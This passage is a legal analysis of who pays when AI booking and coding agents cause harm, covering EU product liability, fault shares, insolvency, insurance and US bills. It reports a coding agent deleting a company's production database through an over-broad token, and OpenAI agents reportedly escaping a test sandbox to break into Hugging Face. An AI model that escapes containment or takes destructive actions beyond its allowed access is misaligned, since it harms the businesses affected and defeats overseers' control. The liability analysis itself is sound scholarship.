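### What the patient has to prove

Under the directive, the patient must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A warning in the chat window that the assistant may make mistakes would not by itself make a defective agent safe.

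It is less clear how safe the public is entitled to expect a booking agent to be. If the receptionists used to send one wrong instruction in 5,000 and the agent sends one in 10,000, the seller will argue that the agent is safer than they were. The patient will argue that nobody expects software to invent a fasting time before an operation. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the seller could have prevented the error by using an approved table of fasting times, but a court could reasonably side with the seller over an error that was harder to prevent.

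The patient would probably need the seller's records, and the directive helps with that. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, such as the message and the medical notes, a court can order the seller to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The seller doesn't disclose the evidence it has to.
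- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes failing to keep logs that the law requires.
- The injury came from an obvious malfunction.

If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complicated, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The seller can rebut each of these presumptions, but it would need evidence about its own software. In a negligence case, by contrast, the patient might never learn what the seller tested.

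The seller's remaining defences are narrow. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after launch if the cause was software still under its control, and software nearly always is when the seller runs the agent itself. In countries that keep the defence, the seller can argue that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that is hard to argue about invented answers, a well-known fault of language models. If the clinic group was also careless, the seller still owes the patient the full amount. A patient who ignored a clear correction from a nurse might get less.

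The model's developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in how the seller designed the agent, and a court might well decide that the missing table was a fault of that kind. *Several parties at fault: proof, shares and the ability to pay* covers how the companies share the cost.

The seller also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient under the directive, so a liability cap in any terms the patient had to accept before opening the chat would have no effect.

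### The three harms compared

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

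| | American product liability | Directive 2024/2853 | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A: injury after wrong instructions | Possible against the seller if the agent counts as a product it distributed, and against the developer if the model was defective | Covered, against the seller and possibly the developer, and against the clinic group if it presents itself as the maker | Negligence; the clinic group's own duty to patients |
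| Harm B: deleted booking database | Probably outside | Outside, because the victim is a company and the data was for work | The seller's contract, up to its cap |
| Harm C: wrong advice about insurance | Outside, because there was no injury or property damage | Outside, because the patients lost only money | Misrepresentation; a binding price quote; consumer law |

In harm B, a patient whose appointment records disappeared couldn't claim under the directive either, since the clinics used those records for work. A patient could claim if the agent had wiped a symptom diary they kept on their own phone, but they would recover nothing for the data if a free backup existed.

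Harm C is the hardest case because product rules don't cover it in either system, and each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. It may also be the most common kind of harm from agents that handle bookings, refunds and bills. In a banking example from ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026, that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The European directive would not shift those losses to the company that sold the agent, however defective the agent was.

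### The AI Liability Directive and what its withdrawal left

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability doesn't cover. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims by companies and claims for lost money where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a victim had proved that a company broke a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

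The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 about bringing it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

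Neither comparison covers the patients in harm C. The charger's maker is liable when the charger hurts someone or burns something, and the new product directive already treats AI software in much the same way. The AI Act's fines wouldn't repay anyone's $300. The stronger case for a new law concerns harms that neither the directive nor the Act compensates, such as lost money and discrimination. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds harm that AI systems cause during testing, before they go on sale, but that problem doesn't arise when a company sells an outcome, because its agent is already at work.

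The withdrawn proposal would have helped the patients in harm C only a little. They would still have had to prove that the clinic group or the seller was careless. For an AI system that isn't high-risk, such as an ordinary booking agent, the presumption would have applied only where a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. In harm C that link may be easy to prove, since 1,000 patients received the same wrong answer.

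Without it, the result depends on national law. French law lets a victim recover for almost any kind of loss caused by someone else's fault, including lost money. German negligence law mainly protects life, health, freedom and property, so a German patient would do better to sue the clinics under the treatment contract. German contract law also makes the clinics liable for the fault of a company they use to carry out their obligations. That would normally include the booking company if those obligations included giving advice about costs.

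EU consumer law may offer a better route. Misleading a consumer about a price is an unfair commercial practice, and since 2022 member states have had to give consumers harmed by such practices access to compensation, on conditions each state can set. The clinics would probably count as the trader even if the seller's software wrote the message. A consumer association can also bring one case on behalf of all 1,000 patients.

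## Several parties at fault: proof, shares and the ability to pay

Under the new European directive, a model developer can be liable to the patient in harm A if a defect in its model made the booking agent defective. In England and the United States, the patient would usually have to prove that the developer was careless. The fifth premise of the thinning argument, that this claim fails because the developer is too remote from the harm, overstates the legal obstacle, at least for injuries, but the proof is difficult and expensive. The claim matters more in an outcome sale because the company most at fault may have little money.

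### What a patient must prove against the developer

In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a motorist sue a car maker after a wooden wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Another company had made the wheel, and Judge Cardozo left open whether the motorist could have sued that company too. He wrote that its carelessness might be "too remote", because the wheel would hurt someone only if the car maker also failed to inspect it. In 1932 the same court allowed such claims against the makers of component parts.

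A model developer is in roughly the wheel maker's position. American courts generally start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. English law reaches a similar result through *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a manufacturer owed a duty to the final consumer because nobody was likely to examine the goods before they reached the consumer. The developer would argue that the seller could and should have examined the model. But a seller can only test how a model behaves, and may never find a rare flaw that the developer knew about and did not disclose.

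The developer usually owes no duty to a patient who has lost only money. In harm C, the wrong advice about insurance, the developer never dealt with the patients or told them anything, so it almost certainly owes them no duty in negligence. The fifth premise is therefore true for harm C.

If there is a duty, the patient has to show that the developer fell short of it, and little defines what a careful developer does. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays for a rogue agent or how careful AI companies must be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules, which would leave courts to work out the standard case by case.

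A clause in the developer's terms forbidding medical use could help either side, since it shows both that the developer foresaw injuries and that it warned the seller. American courts sometimes let a supplier rely on a knowledgeable middleman to pass warnings on. California's Supreme Court accepted that defence in principle in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, but the supplier lost because it hadn't shown that it actually relied on its customer to give warnings. A developer would have trouble using this defence if it licensed its model to a company it knew was booking operations and never mentioned a known problem with changed dates.

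### Causation through the seller's changes and the buyer's settings

Suppose the model tends to repeat an old time after a record changes, and the developer neither fixed this nor told its customers. When an operation moves from the afternoon to the morning, the message still gives the old fasting hours. The patient has to show that a careful developer would probably have prevented the injury.

Replaying the conversation once won't settle that, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, as Gabison and Xian note. An expert would have to run it thousands of times. If the flawed model gets the time wrong in 20 runs out of 10,000 and a corrected one in 5, the correction would have prevented about three errors in four, and the patient has probably proved the point. If the corrected model still gets it wrong 12 times, the correction would have prevented only 40%, and the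 claim against the developer generally fails, even though the developer was careless and made the injury more likely.

The expert can test the other two companies in the same way, by rewriting the seller's instructions to the model or correcting the clinic's record. Either change may make the error disappear. That doesn't defeat the patient's claim, because a harm can have several legal causes, and a careless seller doesn't excuse the developer if the developer should have expected that kind of carelessness. It would be different if the seller had done something extraordinary, such as disabling a safety feature that the developer had told it to leave on. If the seller has trained the model further on its own data, the developer can also argue that the model that wrote the message was no longer the developer's.

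Sometimes the patient can prove that two companies were careless but not which one caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, who could not tell whose pellet had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. A patient could ask a court to apply the same rule, but would first have to prove that both the seller and the developer were careless, which is hard to do.

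Mukherjee and Chang propose a more systematic method, in which a court draws a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and traces how each one's choices contributed to the harm. This could separate the developer's contribution from that of a company that retrained or used the model. But the graph would be hard to fill in, because the patient holds almost none of the information.

### Who holds the records

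| Record | Who normally holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The message | The patient and the seller | That the instructions were wrong |
| The appointment history and the agent's settings | The clinic group and the seller | Whether the agent had the right information |
| The full instructions to the model and its raw answer | The seller | Whether the error came from the seller's software or the model |
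| The model version, test results and earlier reports of the fault | The developer | Whether the developer knew |

If the clinics' receptionists used the software, the clinic group would probably have more of these records, or at least employees who remembered what they saw. In an outcome sale, most of the evidence belongs to two companies the patient has never heard of.

An American patient can demand the records through the court, but usually only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. The patient may need the seller's logs to write that complaint. The disclosure rules in the new European directive ease this problem. A seller that deletes conversations after 90 days may also have nothing left by the time a lawyer writes to it, and the developer may have retired the model, in which case nobody can run the expert's test.

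Regulators could make some of this evidence public. In October 2026, according to Eastland, the Trump administration's AI task force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but it didn't specify the consequences for companies that don't. A public report of an earlier error would help a patient prove that a developer knew about the fault, so developers also have a reason to report as little as they can.

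### PocketOS: four companies and one deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's database, which was hosted by a company called Railway. The case shows how hard it is to divide fault even when everyone agrees on what the software did. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account within about two days, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He attributes the loss to failures by Cursor and Railway and in how the backups worked, and leaves Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

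| Company | What it could have done | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, which used the agent | Kept the access token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup somewhere else | Nothing warned it that a token made for managing web domains could delete data |
| Cursor, which made the agent | Blocked destructive commands or required a person's approval | PocketOS decided what the agent could reach |
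| Railway, which hosted the database | Delayed the deletion or asked for confirmation | The request carried a valid token, like any other automated request |
| Anthropic, which trained the model | Trained it to stop and ask | Other companies chose its tools and permissions |

Railway's version differs from Crane's on points that would change each party's share of fault. Crane says every Railway token has full access and can't be limited to particular tasks. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens already existed, but concedes that the process didn't make clear which one to choose. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. Railway says it also keeps backups at another site, that the deletion made these look unavailable, and that it has since recovered all the data.

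Abdelwahab also admits that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. A jury might never hear about the change, because American federal courts don't admit later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. But it would hear that Railway had already thought the delay worth having on its website.

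Crane relies heavily on a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, replies that a program can't confess to anything, and accuses Crane of shifting responsibility for PocketOS's own decisions. Alvim is right about the confession, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, not a record of why it acted. The agent's command, the token's permissions and the text of the safety rules are much better evidence, and anyone with access can check them.

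On these two accounts, PocketOS and Railway look the most exposed to liability, because each could easily have prevented the loss with an ordinary precaution that had nothing to do with AI. Cursor's share would depend on what it promised. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from altering live systems. Anthropic would be the hardest to hold liable, since neither account describes any carelessness on its part. Both authors were defending their own companies, though, and no court has tested what they say.

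The rental businesses that used PocketOS's software lost the most control. According to Crane, customers arrived on a Saturday morning to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. The businesses had a contract only with PocketOS. They lost time and money but suffered no injury, so a negligence claim against Railway, Cursor or Anthropic would face the same reluctance by courts to compensate financial loss that blocks the patients' claims in harm C.

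PocketOS was using the agent as a tool. If it had bought finished engineering work instead, the seller would have been running the agent, and most of PocketOS's share would probably have moved to the seller. PocketOS would still have had to decide which passwords and tokens to hand over. The clinic group is in the same position in harm B, because a seller can't delete a database that it has no permission to change.

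### Dividing the $1,000,000

Suppose a jury in harm A finds the clinic group 20% at fault, the seller 50% and the developer 30%. The seller has $100,000 and no insurance. The amount the patient receives depends on a liability rule that isn't specific to AI.

In some American states each defendant owes only its own share. The clinic group pays $200,000, the developer pays $300,000, and the seller pays $100,000 of the $500,000 it owes, so the patient receives $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any of them, and the companies then divide the shortfall among themselves. If the clinic group and the developer split the seller's unpaid $400,000 in proportion to their fault, the clinic group takes on $160,000 and the developer $240,000.

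| Rule | Clinic group pays | Seller pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own share | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall split in proportion | $360,000 | $100,000 | $540,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each owes its own share, but the clinic group also answers for the seller | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

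The last row applies if the clinic group has a non-delegable duty to its patients, or if a court treats the seller as the group's legal agent. Even states that have otherwise abandoned joint liability usually make a party that is legally responsible for another's fault pay the other's share. This protects the patient as much as joint and several liability would.

England keeps joint and several liability. Most American states have limited or abolished it. In California, for example, defendants are jointly liable for medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $700,000 of the patient's loss were bills and earnings, the patient could collect at least $850,000 even if the seller paid nothing.

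The results in the table also depend heavily on the fifth premise. If the patient can't prove the claim against the developer, and the jury keeps the same ratio between the other two parties, the clinic group's share rises to about 29% and the seller's to about 71%. Where each owes only its own share, the patient then receives about $386,000.

The same rule makes outcome sales worse for the patient than tool sales. Suppose the clinics' receptionists had sent the message themselves, and the jury put 50% of the fault on the clinic group because a receptionist should have caught the error, 20% on the seller and 30% on the developer. The patient would receive $900,000: $500,000 from the clinic group, $100,000 from the seller and $300,000 from the developer. Selling the booking as a finished outcome costs the patient $300,000 because it moves fault from the clinic group, which can pay, to the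 seller, which can't pay its full share. The patient would not lose this money under joint and several liability.

The objection to joint and several liability is that a party can pay more than its share of the fault. A clinic group that was 20% at fault ends up paying 36% of the damages. But somebody has to bear the $400,000 the seller can't pay, and the clinic group and the developer both chose to do business with the seller, while the patient didn't. A clinic group that knows it might have to pay also has a reason to look at the seller's accounts before signing.

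Gabison and Xian suggest leaving the division of risk between AI providers and users largely to their contracts, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable. That works as long as the company that takes on the risk can pay. The seller might have promised to cover the developer for any claim by a patient, but after paying $540,000 the developer would be trying to collect from a company with no money left.

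### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI suggests that it is optimistic to assume the seller hands its last $100,000 to the patient. Character.AI isn't an outcome seller, but it faced a series of injury claims and agreed in early 2026 to settle five of them, including the *Garcia* case. On October 12 it filed for Chapter 11, under which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale.

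The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributes its cash shortage to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The same article, relying on 404 Media's report of a court filing, puts its August losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because computing power cost far more than users paid. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its filing listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

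*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and that Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, 2026.

A filing like this automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Claimants have to register with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The buyer normally doesn't take on old claims. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) requests court approval for a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The same chatbots can therefore keep running under a new owner that owes nothing for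 harm they caused before the sale. Courts are more protective of people who never had notice of the sale. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some claims over faulty ignition switches proceed against the new General Motors for that reason.

The early filings did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny, so it isn't clear what anyone with an unsettled claim will receive. Several families had also sued Google, and they may be better off because a bankruptcy doesn't usually stop a claim against another defendant. This is why it helps claimants to be able to sue a large company further up the chain.

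Lovo, a smaller AI company that clones voices, filed for Chapter 7 liquidation in May 2026 while voice actors were suing it, according to Sullivan (2026) in *AI Voice Co. Files Ch. 7 Amid Actors' Copyright Suit*. MLex's *Lovo files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in US amid AI voice-cloning lawsuit* reports that it filed less than three weeks before the court was to hear arguments on whether to dismiss the case.

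In the clinic example, suppose the seller owes other unsecured creditors $1,500,000 when the patient wins $500,000 against it. The patient is then owed a quarter of the unsecured debt and receives a quarter of the $100,000, or $25,000, before deducting the bankruptcy lawyers' fees.

### Why a company that cannot pay takes less care

A seller's lack of money also affects how it behaves before anyone gets hurt. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explains that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause treats its own assets as the most it can lose, so it takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity, and buys too little insurance.

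Suppose the seller can cut the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 injury from 3% to 1% by spending $15,000 a year on checking the agent's messages before operations. Expected harm then falls from $30,000 to $10,000 a year. That $20,000 reduction is more than the checks cost, so a careful company would pay for them.

The seller, however, would lose money by taking the precaution. Under strict liability it would owe $1,000,000 for each injury but could pay no more than its $100,000 in assets. The $15,000 precaution would cut its expected payments from $3,000 to $1,000, saving it only $2,000. The seller would need assets of at least $750,000 for the precaution to be worth the expense.

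Shavell found that negligence gives sellers with limited assets a somewhat stronger incentive to take care. A seller that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, even if an injury still happens, so the precaution removes its whole 3% risk of having to pay. Removing that risk is worth $3,000 to a seller with $100,000, which is still far too little to justify the precaution, but a seller with $500,000 would now take it. This assumes that patients can always prove carelessness. If the seller's records are so poor that patients succeed only half the time, a seller would need $1,000,000 before the precaution was worth taking.

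Strict liability spares patients from proving carelessness, but on these numbers it gives a company with few assets slightly less reason to prevent the injury than negligence liability would. Making the clinic group or the developer jointly liable helps with both problems, as long as that party can insist on the check or refuse to deal with a seller that skips it.

### Insurance

Insurance could cover damages the seller can't pay, and it could also give the seller a reason to make its agents safer if the insurer charges less for safer ones. If an insurer covered the whole $1,000,000 and could see whether the seller did the checks, it would have to charge at least $30,000 a year without them and at least $10,000 with them. Spending $15,000 on the checks would then save the seller $20,000 in premiums.

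A seller with $100,000 has little reason to buy insurance, however, because the policy would mostly cover damages the seller couldn't pay anyway. The clinic group would have to require insurance in the contract and read the policy as well as the certificate, since the policy may exclude the harm the group is worried about.

Insurers began adding such exclusions before they had much experience of claims. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a general business policy when the harm arises from generative AI, as in harm A. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and that Berkley's wording applied to any actual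 or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. The clinic group's malpractice insurance might still cover an injury from wrong instructions before surgery, depending on its wording.

Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy suits a buyer whose chatbot gets worse, but it fits harm A poorly, because an agent that has always given one wrong instruction in 10,000 is performing as expected when one of them hurts the patient. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, audits agents against its own safety standard and connects the result to insurance, which is closer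 to the arrangement that would make the seller pay for the checks.

Whether insurers can price the risk depends partly on how similar the claims are. Booking agents ought to be easier to insure than most, because one seller handles thousands of nearly identical conversations and keeps the logs. Sending 15 wrong messages a year instead of 5, out of 50,000, might raise the risk of injury from 1% to 3%. A person reading a small sample would probably miss that difference, but a program that compared every message with an approved table of fasting times would find it. An insurer's figures go out of date when the seller changes the model, so the insurer would need to know about every change.

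A harder problem is that many sellers rely on the same few models. If 100 sellers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1,000,000 claim in a year, the insurer expects to pay $1,000,000, and the chance of ten or more claims is less than one in a million. If all 100 use one model, with a 1% chance of a bad update that injures a patient at every one of them, the insurer still expects to pay $1,000,000 but has a 1% chance of owing $100,000,000. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers can limit this risk by capping coverage at low amounts and insuring sellers that use different models, but low caps again leave the patient without full compensation.

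### What payment by result does reward

Defenders of outcome pricing can reply that it makes sellers careful even without courts or insurers. The seller earns nothing for a failed booking and will lose the customer if it makes too many mistakes. This argument has some merit, since a monthly licence fee gives a seller no such reason to finish each booking. The booking company also has a reason to fix errors that a patient notices straight away, such as the wrong clinic address, because the patient will write back.

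The fee gives the seller almost no reason to prevent the errors behind harm A, since each one costs it at most $2. The threat of losing the customer gives it a stronger reason. If an injury led the clinic group to cancel, the seller would lose $100,000 a year, so a precaution that makes an injury two percentage points less likely is worth $2,000 for each year of business it protects, or $6,000 over three years. Adding the $2,000 in expected damages brings the total to $8,000, still well short of the $15,000.

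A seller with more to lose could decide differently. If it lost ten contracts of that size for a year because of one injury, the precaution would be worth $20,000 in reputation alone. But it would lose those contracts only if the injury became public and customers blamed the seller. Patients tend to blame the clinic, whose name is on the message, and a seller that settles the claim privately may not lose any customers over it.

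In harm C the fee even discourages care, because a false answer about insurance can lead to a booking that a true answer would have prevented.

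## Proposals to settle who answers

Neither the fee nor the fear of losing customers reliably makes a seller careful, so much depends on the law. American legislators disagree about who should be liable, whether the victim should have to prove carelessness, which harms should count, and whether a contract should be able to shift the cost to someone else. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of their bills.

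Several of these proposals respond to a single incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI built and ran the agents itself, and no customer had bought an outcome. Rules designed for that kind of break-in may not help a patient who received the wrong fasting time.

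| Proposal | Who carries most of the burden | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Developers | Introduced September 2025; in the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bills | Developers of the most powerful models | Model texts for legislators, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Announced October 2026 |
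| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | The provider of a consumer's own agent | Introduced July 2026; in the Senate Commerce Committee |
| RISE Act | Licensed professionals who use AI | Introduced June 2025; not passed |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Whether existing law is enough

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prefers existing liability law to new rules, told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland.

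Bessent's principle is stricter than the law he wants to rely on. Today an AI company usually pays only if it was careless, or if a court accepts that its software is a defective product. "Creators" is also ambiguous in an outcome sale, because one company created the model and another created the booking agent. The White House has also obtained safety commitments from AI companies. Trump called them "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but a patient can't sue over a moral commitment.

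In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Gabriel Weil argues that some of what AI agents do leaves no one liable. He calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the problem, because apparently no one at OpenAI intended it, and both the hacking law and the old tort of trespass to someone's property require intent. Hugging Face could still claim negligence, but OpenAI could reply that the loss was purely financial, which courts are reluctant to compensate.

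In the clinic example, Weil's objection is weak for harm A, the injury after wrong instructions, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on anyone's intent. It is much stronger for harm C, where the agent gave wrong advice about insurance, the patients lost only money, and no person knew the message was false.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, and pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. But Ohm warned that intent requirements were written with human offenders in mind, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which goes well beyond what the White House wants.

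### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsor the broadest of the bills, which congress.wiki lists as S. 2937. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives a victim four ways to hold a developer liable:

- The developer designed the AI system carelessly.
- It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
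- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. For this claim the developer is strictly liable, even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

The definition of a developer includes a company that designs or owns an AI system for its own commercial use. An outcome seller would count as a developer even if it never licensed its booking agent to anyone, which removes much of the dispute over products and services. But some would remain because the strict liability claim depends on whether the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". The seller could argue that it sold bookings and never sold or distributed the agent. The patient could answer that Congress is unlikely to have defined developers to include companies that use their own software, only to exclude those companies from the main rule.

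The patient would also find it easier to prove a defect. In a claim about careless design, a court could infer one when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explains it. An invented fasting time fits that description well, but a wrong time copied from the clinics' own leaflet doesn't.

Unusually, the bill counts financial injury as harm, so it would cover the patients in harm C. They could sue together and recover their lawyers' fees, which matters when each has lost $300. A clause in the chat window forbidding class actions would be unenforceable. The patients would still have to show that the agent was carelessly designed, lacked a proper warning or was defective. If the clinics' out-of-date list caused the error, the agent may have worked as designed.

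The clinic group would do less well in harm B, the deleted database, because it probably couldn't sue under the bill as written. The bill defines a claimant broadly enough to include companies, but its section on lawsuits lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. The headings refer to remedies for harm to a "business or consumer", so leaving companies out may be a drafting error.

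The clinic group might still benefit from the section on unconscionable liability limitations. A developer's contract with a deployer (anyone who uses or operates the AI) could not "unreasonably" limit liability, under the Act or state law, for harms the Act covers. If a court found a $100,000 cap unreasonable for a $400,000 loss, the clinic group could pursue the other $300,000 under state law. But the court would have to decide that a buyer of completed bookings "uses" the agent, and the EU's AI Act leaves much the same uncertainty. The section also doesn't mention indemnities, so a seller could argue that a promise by the clinic group to pay the seller's damages shifts liability without limiting it.

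The bill has a special rule for deployers when the seller can't pay. A deployer normally owes nothing under the Act unless it substantially modified the AI or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach, or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer can be liable in its place. In harm A, suppose the seller is insolvent with $100,000 left. If the clinic group counts as a deployer, the patient could collect the whole $1,000,000 from it, and the clinic group could then recover at most $100,000 from the seller.

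This fixes uncollectable liability but creates misplaced liability, since the clinic group pays for a design it couldn't change. That is defensible because the clinic group, unlike the patient, could have asked for the seller's accounts and insurance before signing. But the drafting leaves a gap. The deployer takes the developer's place only when the developer "is not a party" to the lawsuit. If the seller is in court but can't pay, the clinic group can't be dismissed, yet nothing in the rule clearly makes the clinic group pay. When both companies are at fault, the bill makes each jointly and severally liable only for the portion it caused, and it's unclear what "jointly" adds.

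The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even over an earlier harm, according to the sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Sellers would therefore answer for risks they had already priced under the old rules, and insurers would probably object.

### Trahan's draft and two model bills

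On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

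The patient in harm A is such a third party, and would no longer need the seller's test records to prove carelessness. How much the patient can collect depends on who counts as the agent's developer. If only the booking company counts, the patient wins a claim against a company with $100,000. If the company that trained the model also counts, the patient can probably collect in full.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, aims higher up the chain. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, and victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a harm is catastrophic if it reaches one of these thresholds in a single event or over twelve months:

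- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Harm A falls far below these thresholds. If one message in 10,000 is wrong and one wrong message in 500 leads to an injury, one booking in five million ends in an injury. At that rate, 500 injuries in a year would require 2.5 billion bookings. The model bill leaves such cases to ordinary law by design, and it exempts deployers and end users.

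A separate product liability model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) has no such threshold and would do more for the patient. It treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, and each one's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The patient could therefore sue the model developer for a defect in the model, and the developer could not shift all the blame to the booking software.

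Both model bills would also cancel contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto its customers. OpenAI could no longer make the booking company cover a patient's claim against OpenAI. But the booking company isn't a frontier developer, so its contract could still make the clinic group cover a claim against the booking company. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act clearly applies to liability caps but may not apply to indemnities like these.

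### Developers and operators

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, through their AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's October 1 news release, carried by Targeted News Service, "announced" the bill, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have introduced it.

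A proposed US Senate bill would set separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil claims and criminal charges, brought by state attorneys general as well as the federal government.

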